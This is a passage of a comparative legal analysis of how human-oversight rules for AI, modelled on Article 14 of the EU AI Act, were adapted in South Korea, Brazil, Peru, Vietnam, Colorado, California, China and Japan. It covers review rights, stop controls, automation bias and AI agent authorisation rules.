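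A second Korean regulator, the Korea Media and Communications Commission, is already working on something close to this in a law to protect users of AI services. *AI 이용자보호법 윤곽⋯챗봇 과몰입 막고 에이전트 통제권 보장* (서, 2026) describes the outline that the commission's study group presented on 30 November. AI agents would have to stay within the authority the user gave them, ask for confirmation before important actions, keep records and have an immediate stop function. If an agent acted without confirmation and caused harm, the law would presume that the company was at fault. Companies that broke the law's prohibitions or disobeyed corrective orders could face penalties linked to their revenue.

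If parliament passes the bill, South Korea would have a stop control in a statute after all, with stronger sanctions than those in the AI Framework Act. The focus on users also makes more sense here, because someone whose agent books the wrong flight is both the user and the person harmed, while a job applicant can be harmed without being the user. Industry representatives at the presentation objected that the bill would add another layer of overlapping rules.

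### How European is the Korean law?

Commentators disagree about how much of the Korean Act came from the EU. Park argues that it is a less strict version of the EU's AI Act, and that South Korea followed the European model partly because civil society groups and progressive lawmakers wanted strong safeguards and partly because a broad law extended the ministry's powers. IAPP's *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar no bite* argues that the draft decree set "a starkly different course", with the government delaying the law's consequences and narrowing its reach until the regulatory part was largely symbolic. 양 (2025), in *한국 인공지능기본법의 내용과 사회보장제도 내 한계*, calls the Act a mixture of Europe's rights-based model and America's industry-based one, leaning towards industry.

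The statute's text supports the middle position. Article 1, in CSET's *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), pairs the protection of human rights and dignity with "strengthening national competitiveness". Unlike the EU's Act, the Korean Act bans no uses of AI. During the consultation on the decree, civil society groups called the regulation "virtually non-existent" while industry said it would harm competitiveness, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *S. Korea draft decree for AI Basic Act spark backlash*.

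Much of the dispute arises because Park bases the claim of imitation mostly on the statute, while the IAPP bases its claim of departure mostly on the decree. The idea of oversight and the list of neighbouring duties are recognisably European, but the relationship between the parties is not. Park traces that relationship to telecommunications law, the ministry's older field, in which a regulator protects customers from the network operator. This protection makes sense when a telephone company has power over its subscribers. A hospital that buys diagnostic software from a start-up seldom needs it, but the hospital's patients do need protection from mistakes.

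### Brazil copied the list

Brazil's bill took far more of the European wording. In 2022 the Senate appointed a commission of jurists to draft an AI law, and the Senate's president, Rodrigo Pacheco, introduced their text as Bill 2338 in May 2023, when the AI Act was still a proposal. Article 20 of the jurists' draft requires that the people overseeing a high-risk system have the five abilities listed in Article 14 of the AI Act, in the same order, from understanding the system's limitations to interrupting its operation. The jurists also kept the EU's stated purpose of preventing or minimising risks. They translated "monitor" as *controlar*, as the EU's Portuguese translators had done, which suggests they worked from that translation.

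Two things that seem to be missing from the Brazilian draft were not in the European proposal either. The EU added the "safe state" in which a system must stop only during later negotiations. The requirement that overseers have competence, training and authority appeared only in the proposal's preamble, and the EU later moved it into the deployer's duties. Like South Africa's data protection law, the Brazilian draft preserves an earlier version of the European rule. Its lack of an authority requirement is therefore poor evidence for Kahn-Freund's prediction that such duties transfer poorly between legal systems, because the proposal had no binding clause for the Brazilian jurists to leave out. They did drop the "stop" button itself, but kept the power to interrupt.

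Brazil's draft places the human oversight duty on both suppliers and operators of high-risk systems. An operator is whoever uses the system, much like the EU's deployer, so a Brazilian bank using software it built itself would still have the duty.

The jurists went further than the EU in two respects. Article 10 of their draft lets people request human intervention or review of any decision, prediction or recommendation that significantly affects them. Unlike the existing rights to human review, this one would also cover a decision by a loan officer who follows the software's advice. A company could refuse only if human review was provably impossible, and would then have to find another effective way to reconsider the case. Article 11 requires significant human involvement and a final human determination for decisions that are hard to reverse or could endanger life. Article 14 of the AI Act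 does not require a human to make the final decision.

### What the Senate changed

Brazil's Senate approved a revised AI bill on 10 December 2024. The bill distinguishes companies that use a system, which it calls appliers, from developers and distributors, a distinction the Korean statute lacks. It still requires human oversight of high-risk systems to prevent or minimise risks to people's rights and freedoms.

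The Senate's text weakened the right to human review. The right belongs to people affected by high-risk systems, and it takes account of the context, the risk and the state of technology. A lender that refused a review had to prove under the jurists' draft that one was impossible, but under the Senate's text it could argue that human review of small loans is out of proportion to the risk. Brazil tried a similar compromise in the paragraph that President Bolsonaro vetoed in 2019.

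Some amendments in Brazil's Senate would have taken AI systems off the high-risk list if a person supervised them. But the article that defines good supervision applies only to high-risk systems. A company could therefore have left the high-risk category by claiming to supervise its software, without ever having to show that the supervisor understood the output or could reverse it. The approved text has a narrower exception, for AI that performs a limited procedural task or serves as an intermediate tool without influencing the result. South Korea's ministry went some way towards the broader exception in its guidelines, without a vote.

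The Senate also gave the rules more force than South Korea's. The data protection authority would coordinate supervision, and fines could reach 50 million reais (roughly $9 million) per violation.

### Waiting in the Chamber of Deputies

None of this is in force, because the Chamber of Deputies must also approve the bill. Its president, Hugo Motta, postponed the vote in June 2026. The Chamber was still writing its own version, and Motta wanted an agreement with the Senate first, according to Lins's *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado* (2026). In July, Congress postponed the vote until after the October elections, according to Startupi's *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (2026). The deputy in charge of the text, Aguinaldo Ribeiro, was himself campaigning in August, according to PB Agora's *Aguinaldo defende protagonismo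 do Brasil na nova economia digital* (2026).

The bill can still pass after the delay, because under the Chamber's rules bills from the Senate do not lapse when a new legislature begins. But if deputies change the text, it must return to the Senate, and the list of abilities will be open to negotiation again.

A separate bill on consumers' rights in relation to AI could also restore the human reviewer whom two presidents removed from the data protection law. TeleSíntese's *Comissão aprova PL sobre direitos do consumidor de IA* (2026) reports that the Chamber's science and technology committee approved the bill in June, and that it includes a right to human review of automated decisions. That right would not, however, give anyone the means to supervise or stop a system.

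### Korea and Brazil against the seven elements

The table compares the Korean rules in force with the jurists' draft, the most detailed Brazilian version.

| Element | South Korea | Brazil, jurists' draft of 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Design for oversight | In the guidelines, as standards and methods set during development | Yes, suppliers and operators must make oversight possible |
| Understanding | Partly, through explanation plans and training | Yes |
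| Alertness to over-reliance | Only as a general concern in the ethics principles | Yes |
| Override | Not named, though "methods of human involvement" could include it | Yes |
| Stop | A kill switch, in the guidelines | Yes, but with no mention of a safe state |
| Competent overseer with authority | A published contact and training, but no requirement of authority | People responsible for oversight, with no stated qualifications |
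| Review on request | Not in this Act; the data protection law has a limited right | Yes, unless provably impossible |

South Korea kept the general duty and moved most of its content into documents that the ministry can revise without parliament. Officials can therefore add a rule for agents faster than a legislature could. But a Korean court asked to enforce Article 34 could rely only on the one line and the decree, and could disregard the kill switch.

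Both countries have civil law systems, so who drafted each text explains the difference better than legal tradition does. Legal scholars and judges with no industry to promote wrote Brazil's first version, while a ministry responsible for both regulating and fostering AI wrote South Korea's. When politicians took over the Brazilian text, they too began to add qualifications. The clauses that cost companies most were the ones weakened, as Kahn-Freund would have expected.

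### Peru and Vietnam

Peru legislated on AI before South Korea, Brazil or the EU. Park dates its Law 31814 to July 2023. The law is short and mainly promotes the use of AI. As in South Korea, the executive wrote the operative rules, which Peru's government issued in September 2025 as Supreme Decree 115-2025-PCM. The decree calls for human oversight of high-risk uses and took effect on 22 January 2026, the same day as the Korean Act. A digital secretariat in the prime minister's office is responsible for the rules and also for promoting AI.

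Vietnam passed its AI law on 10 December 2025, and the law has applied since 1 March 2026. It replaced the AI provisions in a law on the digital technology industry that had been in force for only two months. Its principles require that people keep control of AI systems and can intervene in what the systems do, and providers of high-risk systems must take this into account when designing them.

Of the seven elements, Vietnam's law clearly includes design for oversight. Its power to "intervene" is broad enough to cover both override and stop, but the law doesn't distinguish between them. A provider that lets staff correct individual outputs could therefore argue that it has done enough, even if nobody can switch the system off. Peru's general call for oversight leaves more to interpretation. Ministries in both countries will interpret these rules first, and neither country has created an independent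 regulator to challenge their interpretations.

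## What did Colorado and California turn human oversight into?

Colorado passed the first broad American law on high-risk AI in May 2024 and replaced it two years later without applying it. The new law, SB 26-189, takes effect on 1 January 2027. It defines human review in more detail than any statute discussed so far, but gives people few chances to request it. California's rules on automated decisions start to bind businesses on the same day, but they don't apply to a business that involves a human enough in its decisions.

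### The law that never applied

Colorado's 2024 law, SB 24-205, used the EU's terms "high-risk" and "deployer" but had the narrower aim of preventing discrimination by algorithms. A system was high-risk if it made, or was a substantial factor in making, a "consequential decision" about someone's job, loan, home or similar interest. Developers and deployers had to take reasonable care to protect people from discrimination. Deployers also had to run a risk management programme and assess each system's impact at least once a year.

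The law's closest equivalent to Article 14 was a requirement that developers document how a person should monitor the system in use. It did not require anyone to build in an override or a stop control. People could appeal adverse decisions unless an appeal was against their interests, for example because delay might endanger their life. The appeal had to allow for human review "if technically feasible", but the law did not specify what the reviewer had to know or do.

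Governor Jared Polis signed the law with reservations and asked for changes. Deployers were to comply from February 2026, but the legislature postponed the date to 30 June. *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026) reports that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued over the law in April 2026. On 1 May Senator Robert Rodriguez, who had sponsored the original, introduced a replacement. The Senate passed the replacement by 34 votes to 1 and the House by 57 to 6, and Polis signed it on 14 May (Colorado General Assembly, *Automated Decision-Making Technology*, 2026).

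Mills describes enforcement as suspended because of the lawsuit. The suspension has had little practical effect, since the legislature repealed the law xAI challenged before that law took effect, and the new one does not apply until January. The attorney general has continued to write rules for the new law. The suit's timing suggests that it added to the pressure for repeal, but the old law was already in trouble. The National Law Review's *Colorado's SB 26-189* (2026) also mentions two years of delays and failed amendments.

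The legislature dropped most of what had made the 2024 law resemble a European one. The law firm Davis Polk lists the risk management programmes, the impact assessments and the duty of reasonable care among the provisions removed. The legislature kept the appeal to a human but rewrote it.

### "Meaningful human review"

Under the definition of human review in the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, the deployer must designate a reviewer with authority to "approve, modify, or override" the decision. The reviewer must consider the available relevant primary evidence, be trained for the task, "not default to the system output", and have enough information to understand that output.

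The attorney general must adopt rules on this right by 1 January 2027. The Colorado Department of Law published the first draft, *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), on 11 August and revised it on 6 October. The August draft shows how much a regulator can derive from each part of the definition.

The August draft deals directly with authority, the hardest requirement in the EU's Article 26. Senior managers may not steer the reviewer, and the company must shield the reviewer from retaliation. Where feasible, the reviewer should be neither the person who made the original decision nor that person's subordinate. An investigator may still struggle to prove steering, because a manager can do it by setting a target for how many decisions staff overturn, without mentioning a particular case.

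Article 14 has no counterpart to the condition on primary evidence. Its overseer must be able to interpret the output but need not examine the evidence behind it. In one of the draft's examples, a property company declines to renew a tenant's lease after its software counts several violations of the rental agreement and predicts that the tenant won't pay. The tenant points out that investigators had cleared them of some of these violations. The software has no access to the investigators' findings, so running it again would change nothing, and the reviewer has to read the findings.

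The draft requires training to cover accuracy and objectivity, the information the system considers, and the subject itself, well enough for the reviewer to recognise when more evidence would help.

Colorado addresses automation bias by requiring that a reviewer "does not default to the system output." Article 14 requires only that an overseer be able to *remain aware* of that bias, which brief training might achieve. Colorado's standard is stricter because the reviewer must not give in to the bias, but it is hard to apply to a single case, since a reviewer who confirms a refusal may have thought about it carefully. A pattern is easier to judge. The draft requires companies to record when each review took place, what evidence the reviewer had and why they decided as they did, so the attorney general could see if someone had confirmed 400 refusals out of 400 at two minutes each.

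The last condition covers the output's intended use, its material limitations, the categories of data that went into it and the principal factors behind it. Developers can keep their source code and model weights secret, but they must give deployers instructions for monitoring and human review. Under the draft, a deployer that cannot explain how its software influenced a decision also breaches its duty to inform the person affected. Companies that want to screen tenants with a large language model may find it difficult to give that explanation.

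The August draft is not always consistent. It forbids using automated decision-making technology to assist the review, which closes the gap left in Brazil, where a second program may arguably review the first. But it also allows the company to correct software that malfunctioned and run the decision again. In another example, a shop's software refuses a customer a store credit card, and the reviewer checks only that the software worked and that the customer's credit score was below the threshold. The draft says no substantive review of the evidence is necessary there, which is hard to reconcile with the statute unless the credit score counts as the primary evidence.

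Business groups want a less detailed rule. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, written for the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) objects that the October version is still more prescriptive than the statute. But Crenshaw describes the statute as requiring only a trained reviewer with authority to override, which leaves out its requirements on evidence and information and its ban on defaulting to the system's output.

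### Who can get a review, and when

People have a right to a review only after an "adverse outcome", such as a refusal, a dismissal or materially worse terms. Nobody has to supervise the software before then. The deployer has 30 days to tell the person about the outcome and the software's role in it, and the person then has to ask for a review. Under the August draft, the deployer has another 45 days to complete the review. The draft would, "where possible", suspend the adverse outcome until the review is finished, which matters to a tenant who has to move by a set date.

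The deployer owes a review only "to the extent commercially reasonable". The 2024 wording, "if technically feasible", was stricter, because a deployer can nearly always find a human to look at a file but can often argue that this costs too much. The draft puts the burden of proof on the deployer and lists factors to weigh, including the harm and whether it is reversible, the deployer's size, the cost, and the supply of qualified reviewers. If the outcome is a severe and irreversible denial of a basic human need, the draft presumes that a review is reasonable. The deployer can rebut this by showing that a review is technically or financially impossible or could not change the result.

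Some groups of people fall outside the Act. It covers work only where there is or may be an employer-employee relationship, so a Denver driver who is an independent contractor would probably have no right to a review under it if a platform deactivated their account. Health-care providers covered by federal privacy law are largely exempt except as employers, and insurers that follow Colorado's rules on algorithms count as compliant.

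Only the attorney general can enforce the Act. A company normally gets 60 days to correct a violation first, but the attorney general can skip this step for knowing or repeated violations, and the requirement expires in 2030. The legislature gave the Department of Law an extra $46,190 for this work in 2026–27, assuming it would need 0.4 of a full-time employee. Crenshaw also quotes a cover letter in which the department promised to focus at first on "egregious and intentional violations", much as South Korea's ministry did. People can still sue under existing discrimination law, and a company cannot defend itself in such a suit by showing that it complied with the Act.

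### What counts as material influence

In one respect, Colorado's Act goes further than nearly all the laws that descend from the European right to human review. Those laws apply when software decides alone or without meaningful human involvement. Colorado's applies whenever a tool's output "materially influences" a decision, even if a person signs it. The output must be more than a *de minimis* (trivial) factor and must affect the outcome, for instance by scoring or ranking people. Incidental and clerical uses do not count. The Act plainly covers the recruiter who approves every rejection unread, a case that was difficult under the Korean guidelines.

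The phrase may come from the EU AI Act. Under Article 6, a system on the Act's high-risk list can avoid that classification if it poses no significant risk, "including by not materially influencing the outcome of decision making". The EU and Colorado texts also both make an exception for narrow procedural tasks. If Colorado's drafters borrowed the phrase, they took wording that exempts systems from the EU's high-risk rules and used it to define which systems their own rules cover. They left out the EU's limit on that exemption, under which a listed system that profiles people is always high-risk.

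How broadly Colorado's requirement applies depends on the attorney general. The Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) offered two standards and asked the public to choose between them.

| | Standard 1 | Standard 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A *de minimis* factor is | One with a trifling, trivial or incidental impact | One that is not a substantial factor |
| If other factors mattered more | The output can still count | The output may not count, if they played a significantly larger role |
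| Evidence that takes the tool outside the Act | The person recorded a judgment before seeing the output, never saw it, decided against it, or applied a fixed cut-off | The person independently reviewed substantial other information that supported the outcome, with the authority and knowledge to decide |

Suppose a letting agent sees that software scored an applicant 38 out of 100, then reads the references and bank statements and rejects the applicant. Under Standard 1, the score probably had more than a trivial effect, so the applicant gets a notice and can ask for a review. Under Standard 2, the agent's employer can argue that the references and statements mattered much more, and the applicant may get neither. Standard 2 also fits the statute's wording poorly, because an effect can be more than trivial without being substantial.

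The department chose Standard 2 in its October draft, according to Crenshaw, who welcomed the choice. The technology trade association CCIA (2026) had asked for something similar, a presumption that general-purpose AI tools fall outside the Act when a human "retains full decision authority", and pointed to California as the model.

Both standards presume that an output about a person materially influenced a decision if the decision-maker saw the output and the decision was consistent with it, unless the company shows otherwise. Crenshaw objects that this confuses correlation with causation. A careful reviewer who reaches the same answer as accurate software is presumed to have been influenced by it, so companies have less reason to employ one. That fairly describes the initial presumption, but a careless reviewer also agrees with the software, and only the company holds the evidence that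 could distinguish the two. Crenshaw acknowledges that the October draft accepts independent review and other records made at the time as a rebuttal. Of all the evidence in either standard, a judgment recorded before the score appeared is the easiest to check, because timestamps show which came first.

### California's test

California's privacy agency wrote its rules under the California Consumer Privacy Act, and the state approved them in September 2025. They took effect in January 2026, but businesses have until 1 January 2027 to comply with the part on automated decision-making technology (ADMT).

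The regulations define ADMT as technology that processes personal information and uses computation to replace human decision-making, or substantially replace it. To "substantially replace" it means to use the output to make a decision without human involvement. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, sets out what human involvement requires. The reviewer must:

- know how to interpret and use the output;
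- review and analyse the output and any other relevant information;
- have the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis.

If a business meets all three conditions, its software is not ADMT, and the rules don't require the business to tell people about the software in advance, explain how it produced the result, or offer an alternative. An earlier draft also covered software whose output was a key factor in a human's decision, which is close to Colorado's approach. The agency removed that wording in 2025.

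Businesses that do use ADMT for significant decisions must generally either let people opt out and have the decision made another way, or let them appeal to a human with authority to overturn the result. One exception covers businesses that use ADMT solely to assess whether applicants can do a job, provided that the tool works for that purpose and does not unlawfully discriminate. Under this exception, a California employer could let software alone reject applicants without offering them human review.

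California's rules also apply to fewer organisations than Colorado's. As Zweifel-Keegan points out, California covers only businesses that meet one of three thresholds, such as about $28 million in annual revenue or data on 100,000 consumers or households, whereas Colorado's Act has no size limit and includes non-profits. California's list of covered decisions also omits insurance and public benefits.

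### How a duty becomes an exemption

Under the EU AI Act, an employer that assigns a competent person to oversee its hiring software has met one duty and must still meet the others. In California, assigning the same person exempts the software from the rules. The overseer needs similar qualities under both laws, but in California appointing one is optional and serves as a way to avoid regulation.

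California's approach could work well if a business really does have someone analyse every case. The review would benefit everyone, including people who would never have appealed, and it would happen before the decision, when mistakes are easiest to correct. In Colorado, the review happens weeks later and covers only people who appealed.

Staff time creates the opposite incentive, as a made-up example shows. Suppose a large rental company receives 1,000 applications and its software recommends refusing 300. If staff spend ten minutes on each application, the work takes about 167 hours. If the company lets the software decide and one in twenty of the refused applicants appeals, staff spend 15 hours on 15 appeals, at an hour each. But if staff glance at every application for 30 seconds and approve the recommendation, they need only about eight hours, and the company can tell itself that it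 uses no ADMT and doesn't have to offer appeals.

A 30-second human review fails California's test, since nobody can analyse a rental application in that time. But the company itself judges whether its review passes. If it decides that it does, it sends no notice, and a refused applicant has no reason to suspect that software was involved. British regulators met the same problem when they found how many organisations call their systems "decision support". This kind of exemption therefore needs more inspection than a duty does, because the people with the strongest motive to complain don't know they have grounds to.

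The exemption will mostly attract businesses whose staff already read the files and businesses that hope a quick look will count. It changes little for the first group. Some companies in between might add a real reviewer if the notices and appeals are burdensome enough, but that incentive weakens as the state makes those requirements easier to meet.

Standard 2 of Colorado's draft rules depends on whether the decision-maker reviewed other information, understood the subject and had the authority to decide, which is California's test in slightly different words. Colorado's statute uses these qualities to define the review that a person can demand after a decision, but the draft rules use nearly the same qualities to determine whether that person can demand anything. In October, the privacy group EPIC and two other consumer organisations told the attorney general that deployers could use provisions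 in the draft to evade responsibility.

### Hollowed out, or more precise?

In Colorado, consumer protection law arguably stripped a European idea of its substance. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), the new Act replaces duties of care and risk assessments with notices. The Act treats a violation as a deceptive trade practice, as if the main wrong were misleading a customer. The person affected becomes a consumer with a complaint, and the company can answer that dealing with it costs too much.

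On the other reading, Colorado worked out what meaningful review is, which Europe had not done. PYMNTS's *Colorado Refines, Rather Than Retreats From, AI Regulation* (2026) takes the favourable view in its title. The law firm Seyfarth writes that the draft rules would make human review "a staffed, documented process". Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right to "human intervention" but leaves regulators and courts to decide what that requires.

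| Element | Colorado, 2024 | Colorado, 2026 | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design for oversight | No | No, only instructions from the developer | No |
| Understanding | Through the developer's documents | Required of the reviewer | A condition of the exemption |
| Alertness to over-reliance | No | The reviewer must not default to the output | Implied, since the reviewer must analyse the output |
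| Override | Only through an appeal | Only through a review | A condition of the exemption, and in appeals |
| Stop | No | No | No |
| Competent overseer with authority | No | Only for reviews | A condition of the exemption |
| Review on request | Appeal, with a human if technically feasible | Yes, if commercially reasonable | Appeal or opt-out, with exceptions |

The second reading is right about the review itself. The proper comparison for what Colorado lost is the 2024 law, which provided for human review without saying what the reviewer should do. A Colorado tenant who gets a review in 2027 should get a better one than that law guaranteed, and probably a better one than the text of Article 22 guarantees.

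Colorado gave up the duties that would have made companies look for problems before anyone was harmed. Neither Colorado nor California requires providers to design systems that people can supervise, or deployers to have someone watch a system while it runs. Neither state requires a stop control, though other state laws deal separately with the most capable models. Colorado had never adopted these elements of Article 14 of the EU AI Act, so it did not lose them in 2026. Its 2024 law borrowed the EU's risk category and division of roles and applied them to American concerns about discrimination.

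Kahn-Freund's prediction holds fairly well here. The individual right survived, but pressure from companies eliminated the duties that would have changed how they run themselves. What he called dilution also appears in the words "commercially reasonable" and in the lack of any way for a consumer to enforce the right in court.

Colorado's status as a common law state matters less because only the attorney general can sue, and there is funding for less than half a full-time position to do the work. Judges may therefore have few chances to settle what "default" or "authority" means. The definitions will come mainly from the department's rules, much as they came from a ministry in South Korea, though Colorado's rules will be binding, unlike the ministry's.

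## What does human oversight become in China and Japan?

In Colorado, human review is meant to help people whom the software turned down. China's AI rules also call for people to step in, but often to benefit the government or the company. Japan's AI Promotion Act does not require anyone to step in, although Japanese ministries advise businesses on when a person should do so.

### Editors, annotators and ethics reviewers

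China's rules on recommendation algorithms have applied since March 2022. Article 11 requires platforms to set up mechanisms for "manual intervention" and to use home pages, trending lists and pop-ups to promote information in line with mainstream values. Suppose software ranks a celebrity scandal first and an editor replaces it with a report on a party congress. The editor has overridden an output, which is one of the seven elements of oversight. But the editor did so to satisfy the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, and the original ranking may not have harmed anyone.

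The rules on "deep synthesis", meaning software that generates or alters text, images, sound or video, followed in January 2023. Their stated aims include promoting "core socialist values" and protecting national security. Article 10 requires providers to review what users enter and what the software produces by "technical or manual" means, so a company can comply without a human reviewer.

The generative AI rules of August 2023 are milder. The law firm Zhong Lun (2023) compared the draft with the final version and found the final duties more restrained, although the CAC and its partner agencies had added national security to the stated purposes. Article 8 requires companies to train the annotators who label training data and to check samples of their work, which is oversight of people rather than of a machine. A 2024 document from China's cybersecurity standards committee adds a human check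 before launch. Assessors put at least 1,000 test questions to the model, and at least 90% of the answers must pass. The list of risks they look for begins with violations of core socialist values and also includes discrimination.

Ethics review involves people earlier. Ten government departments published trial measures on AI ethics review on 2 April 2026, with immediate effect. The law firm Han Kun (2026) says they turn abstract principles into procedures that someone can check.

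China's general rules on science ethics, in force since December 2023, already listed three kinds of AI development for expert review. One is algorithms that can mobilise public opinion, which is a political concern. The others are human-machine systems that strongly affect behaviour, emotions or health, and highly autonomous decision systems used where safety or health is at risk. The reviewers judge the project, so they can stop a dangerous design, but they won't see the mistakes the finished system makes about individual patients or drivers.

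### When a user is in danger

The clearest duty to put a person in charge of a running system appeared in a Chinese draft on companion chatbots but was later dropped. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), Chinese policy discussions often cite the case of Character.ai, an American chatbot company that a mother sued after her teenage son's suicide. China's concern about these chatbots therefore came partly from abroad, although it had no foreign rule to copy.

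The CAC's draft measures (2025), published on 27 December, required providers to recognise users' emotional states and to prepare reply templates for high-risk situations. If a user explicitly talked about suicide or self-harm, a human had to take over the conversation (*you rengong jieguan duihua*), and the provider had to contact the user's guardian or emergency contact.

Five government bodies issued the final measures on 10 April 2026, and they took effect on 15 July, as Chen (2026), in *New Rules to Regulate Human-like AI Interactive Services*, confirms. The full translation in Geopolitechs' *China Rolls Out Interim Regulations on AI Human-Like Interaction Services* (2026) shows what a provider must do now:

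1. At registration, it asks the user for necessary information, such as their age and a guardian or emergency contact.
2. While the service runs, it identifies risks to the user's safety, subject to their privacy.
3. If the user shows extreme emotions, it generates soothing content and encourages them to seek help.
4. If the user clearly expresses an intention to attempt suicide or self-harm, or faces a major financial loss, it takes "necessary intervention measures", such as providing assistance, and promptly contacts the guardian or emergency contact.

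No step requires an employee to join the conversation. The Japanese translation by the law firm City-Yuwa (2026) also has no human takeover in Article 13. The draft would also have required providers to cover human takeovers in their safety assessments, but the final text includes only "intervention management". A provider could now automate every step, including the message to a relative.

Geopolitechs counts this among several rigid requirements that the authorities relaxed for practical reasons. A service with millions of users would need trained staff day and night, and an untrained employee might do harm. But an employee could notice that a user was quoting a song, or that a threat was more serious than its wording suggested. The final measures leave human intervention to whoever answers the phone, who may be a loving parent or the person the user is afraid of.

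In other respects, the final text protects more people. The draft required emergency contacts only for minors and elderly users, but Article 12 has no such limit. Financial loss can now also trigger a call. Dong and Wang (2026), writing in a Chinese social science journal, still find the categories of vulnerable users too crude and want the rules to consider a person's mental state. They also want separate duties for direct and indirect providers, because the measures do not make clear enough whom they regulate. South Korea's AI Framework Act is similarly unclear about whom it regulates.

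The measures cover only services that simulate a human personality and offer continuing emotional interaction. They exclude work assistants and customer service bots without such interaction, although a desperate person may well confide in one. Caixin Global (2026) reported that Alibaba and ByteDance disabled persona features in their chatbots as the rules took effect. Removing the persona may take a product outside the measures, much as adding a human reviewer can take a Californian business outside that state's rules.

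The fines probably did not drive that decision. They are at most 100,000 yuan, or 200,000 yuan (roughly $28,000) if the violation harms someone's life or health. The authorities can also order a provider to stop the service, and app stores must remove apps that break the rules, which would cost a large company far more.

### The user's final say over AI agents

On 8 May 2026, the CAC and two other bodies issued a policy document on AI agents. Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents* (2026) translates it in full. Point 6 calls for clear boundaries between decisions only the user may make, decisions that need the user's authorisation, and decisions the agent may make alone. Users must keep the right to know what the agent decides and the "ultimate decision-making authority" over it.

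For a travel agent program, that might mean that it compares fares on its own, asks before booking, and never agrees to a loan. The document does not assign particular actions to the three groups. The three-way division resembles one that the Korean researcher Jeong Jun-hwa proposed.

Geopolitechs compares this with European discussions of "meaningful human control". The comparison works for the person who gives the agent its instructions, but not for other people the agent affects. If an employer uses an agent to reject job applicants, the employer is the user and keeps the final say. The applicants gain nothing from point 6, just as they gain little from the Korean Act's protection of users.

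The document also calls for stronger "human-machine collaborative review, interception, and blocking" to prevent systemic security risks. It does not specify whether the person doing the blocking would answer to the company or to the authorities.

These provisions are not yet enforceable duties. Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026) calls the document "guidelines", and much of it covers what agencies and industry should develop. China Policy's *standardising application and innovative development of AI agents* (2026) notes that the State Council's 2026 legislative plan calls for faster work on AI legislation, so the guidelines could lead to binding rules.

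### Is it all supervision of content?

Commentators often claim that "oversight" in Chinese AI law means the state supervising content. The table sorts the provisions by whom the human serves.

| Rules | Where a person comes in | Whom that person mainly serves | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation algorithms, 2022 | Staff change what prominent pages show | The regulator | Binding |
| Deep synthesis, 2023 | Staff may review inputs and outputs, but software can do it instead | The regulator | Binding |
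| Generative AI, 2023 | Annotators label data and the company checks samples | The company and the regulator | Binding |
| AI ethics review, 2026 | Reviewers examine projects | The developing organisation and the public | In force on a trial basis |
| Companion chatbots, draft of 2025 | Staff take over the conversation | The user | Dropped |
| Companion chatbots, 2026 | The provider alerts a guardian or emergency contact | The user | Binding |
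| AI agents, 2026 | The user authorises actions and has the final say | The user | Policy only |

The claim fits the rules of 2022 and 2023 fairly well. Zhao (2026), in *China's new AI rules*, also finds that the earlier regulations focused on content safety, algorithm governance and data protection. Even then there were exceptions. The recommendation rules let users switch off personalised recommendations, which the platform must then stop immediately. Article 24 of the data protection law lets people refuse some fully automated decisions.

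The companion measures fit the claim much less well. They ban content that subverts the state or promotes "historical nihilism", the party's term for unwelcome accounts of its past. But they also forbid providers to make emotional dependence a goal of the service, and Article 19 requires the service to stop promptly when a user asks to leave, without trying to keep them talking. The draft would have required providers to report to the authorities when they restricted or cut off a user who posed a major safety risk. The final Article 24 instead covers risks in the service, and requires the provider to limit or suspend it and keep records, but doesn't mention a report. The CAC would probably not have dropped the reporting requirement if the state's only interest were surveillance.

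Some of these duties resemble EU duties but serve a different purpose. The EU gives the stop control to the overseer of a high-risk system, who may be protecting someone else, while Article 19 gives it to the customer. Both systems also address over-reliance, but the EU rules cover professionals who trust a machine's recommendation too readily, while the Chinese measures cover lonely users who cannot stop using a chatbot. The Chinese remedy includes a reminder after two hours of continuous use, which would not keep a recruiter from approving every rejection without reading it.

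### Japan's Act has nothing to attach a duty to

Japan's parliament passed the AI Promotion Act in May 2025. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Comparative table* lists it alongside the EU and Korean laws, and most of the Japanese column is empty. The Act does not sort AI by risk, ban any uses or impose penalties. In the EU and South Korea, the oversight duty applies only to systems in the high-risk or high-impact category. Japan's Act has no such category, so the legislature would have had to require oversight of all AI or of none.

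The Act mainly instructs the government, which must promote research, write guidelines consistent with international standards, and set up a strategy headquarters under the prime minister. Article 7 requires businesses to cooperate with government measures on the use of AI but does not specify what a business must do, so a prosecutor could not use it to require a business to appoint an overseer.

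Two ministries had explained the reasons for this approach in their *AI Guidelines for Business*, issued in April 2024 and revised that November. Japan's workforce is shrinking, and the government hopes AI will make up for some of the lost labour. Legislation also lags behind the technology, and detailed rules of conduct might discourage innovation. The ministries therefore chose non-binding "soft law" that sets goals and lets businesses decide how to meet them. Existing laws, such as those on data protection and particular industries, still apply.

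These arguments are stronger against detailed rules than against a general duty. A law could require effective oversight of hiring software and leave the method to employers, much as Article 14 leaves many details to providers. The objection about delay has some merit, though. The Japanese ministries revised their text within seven months, while the EU's high-risk rules for AI in regulated products will not apply until August 2028.

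### What the guidelines ask of businesses

The guidelines address developers, providers and business users, including public bodies. A Japanese employer that buys hiring software is a business user, so the advice covers it, while South Korea's ministry left such employers without a duty.

Three passages deal with human judgment. Under the first, on human-centred AI, businesses should watch for automation bias and take necessary measures against it. Under the second, on safety, they should keep AI under human control, monitoring it and responding where needed, depending on how serious and how likely a violation of people's rights would be. Under the third, on fairness, they should consider having a person exercise judgment at suitable points instead of leaving the decision to AI alone.

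The guidelines therefore contain versions of several elements of Article 14, but in weaker language. An employer that considers using a human reviewer, decides that one would cost too much and records its reasons has arguably followed the third passage. The guidelines also let businesses take their limited resources into account. On automation bias, they go further than Article 14, at least on paper, because they call for measures against over-reliance, not just awareness of it.

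### Guidance without penalties

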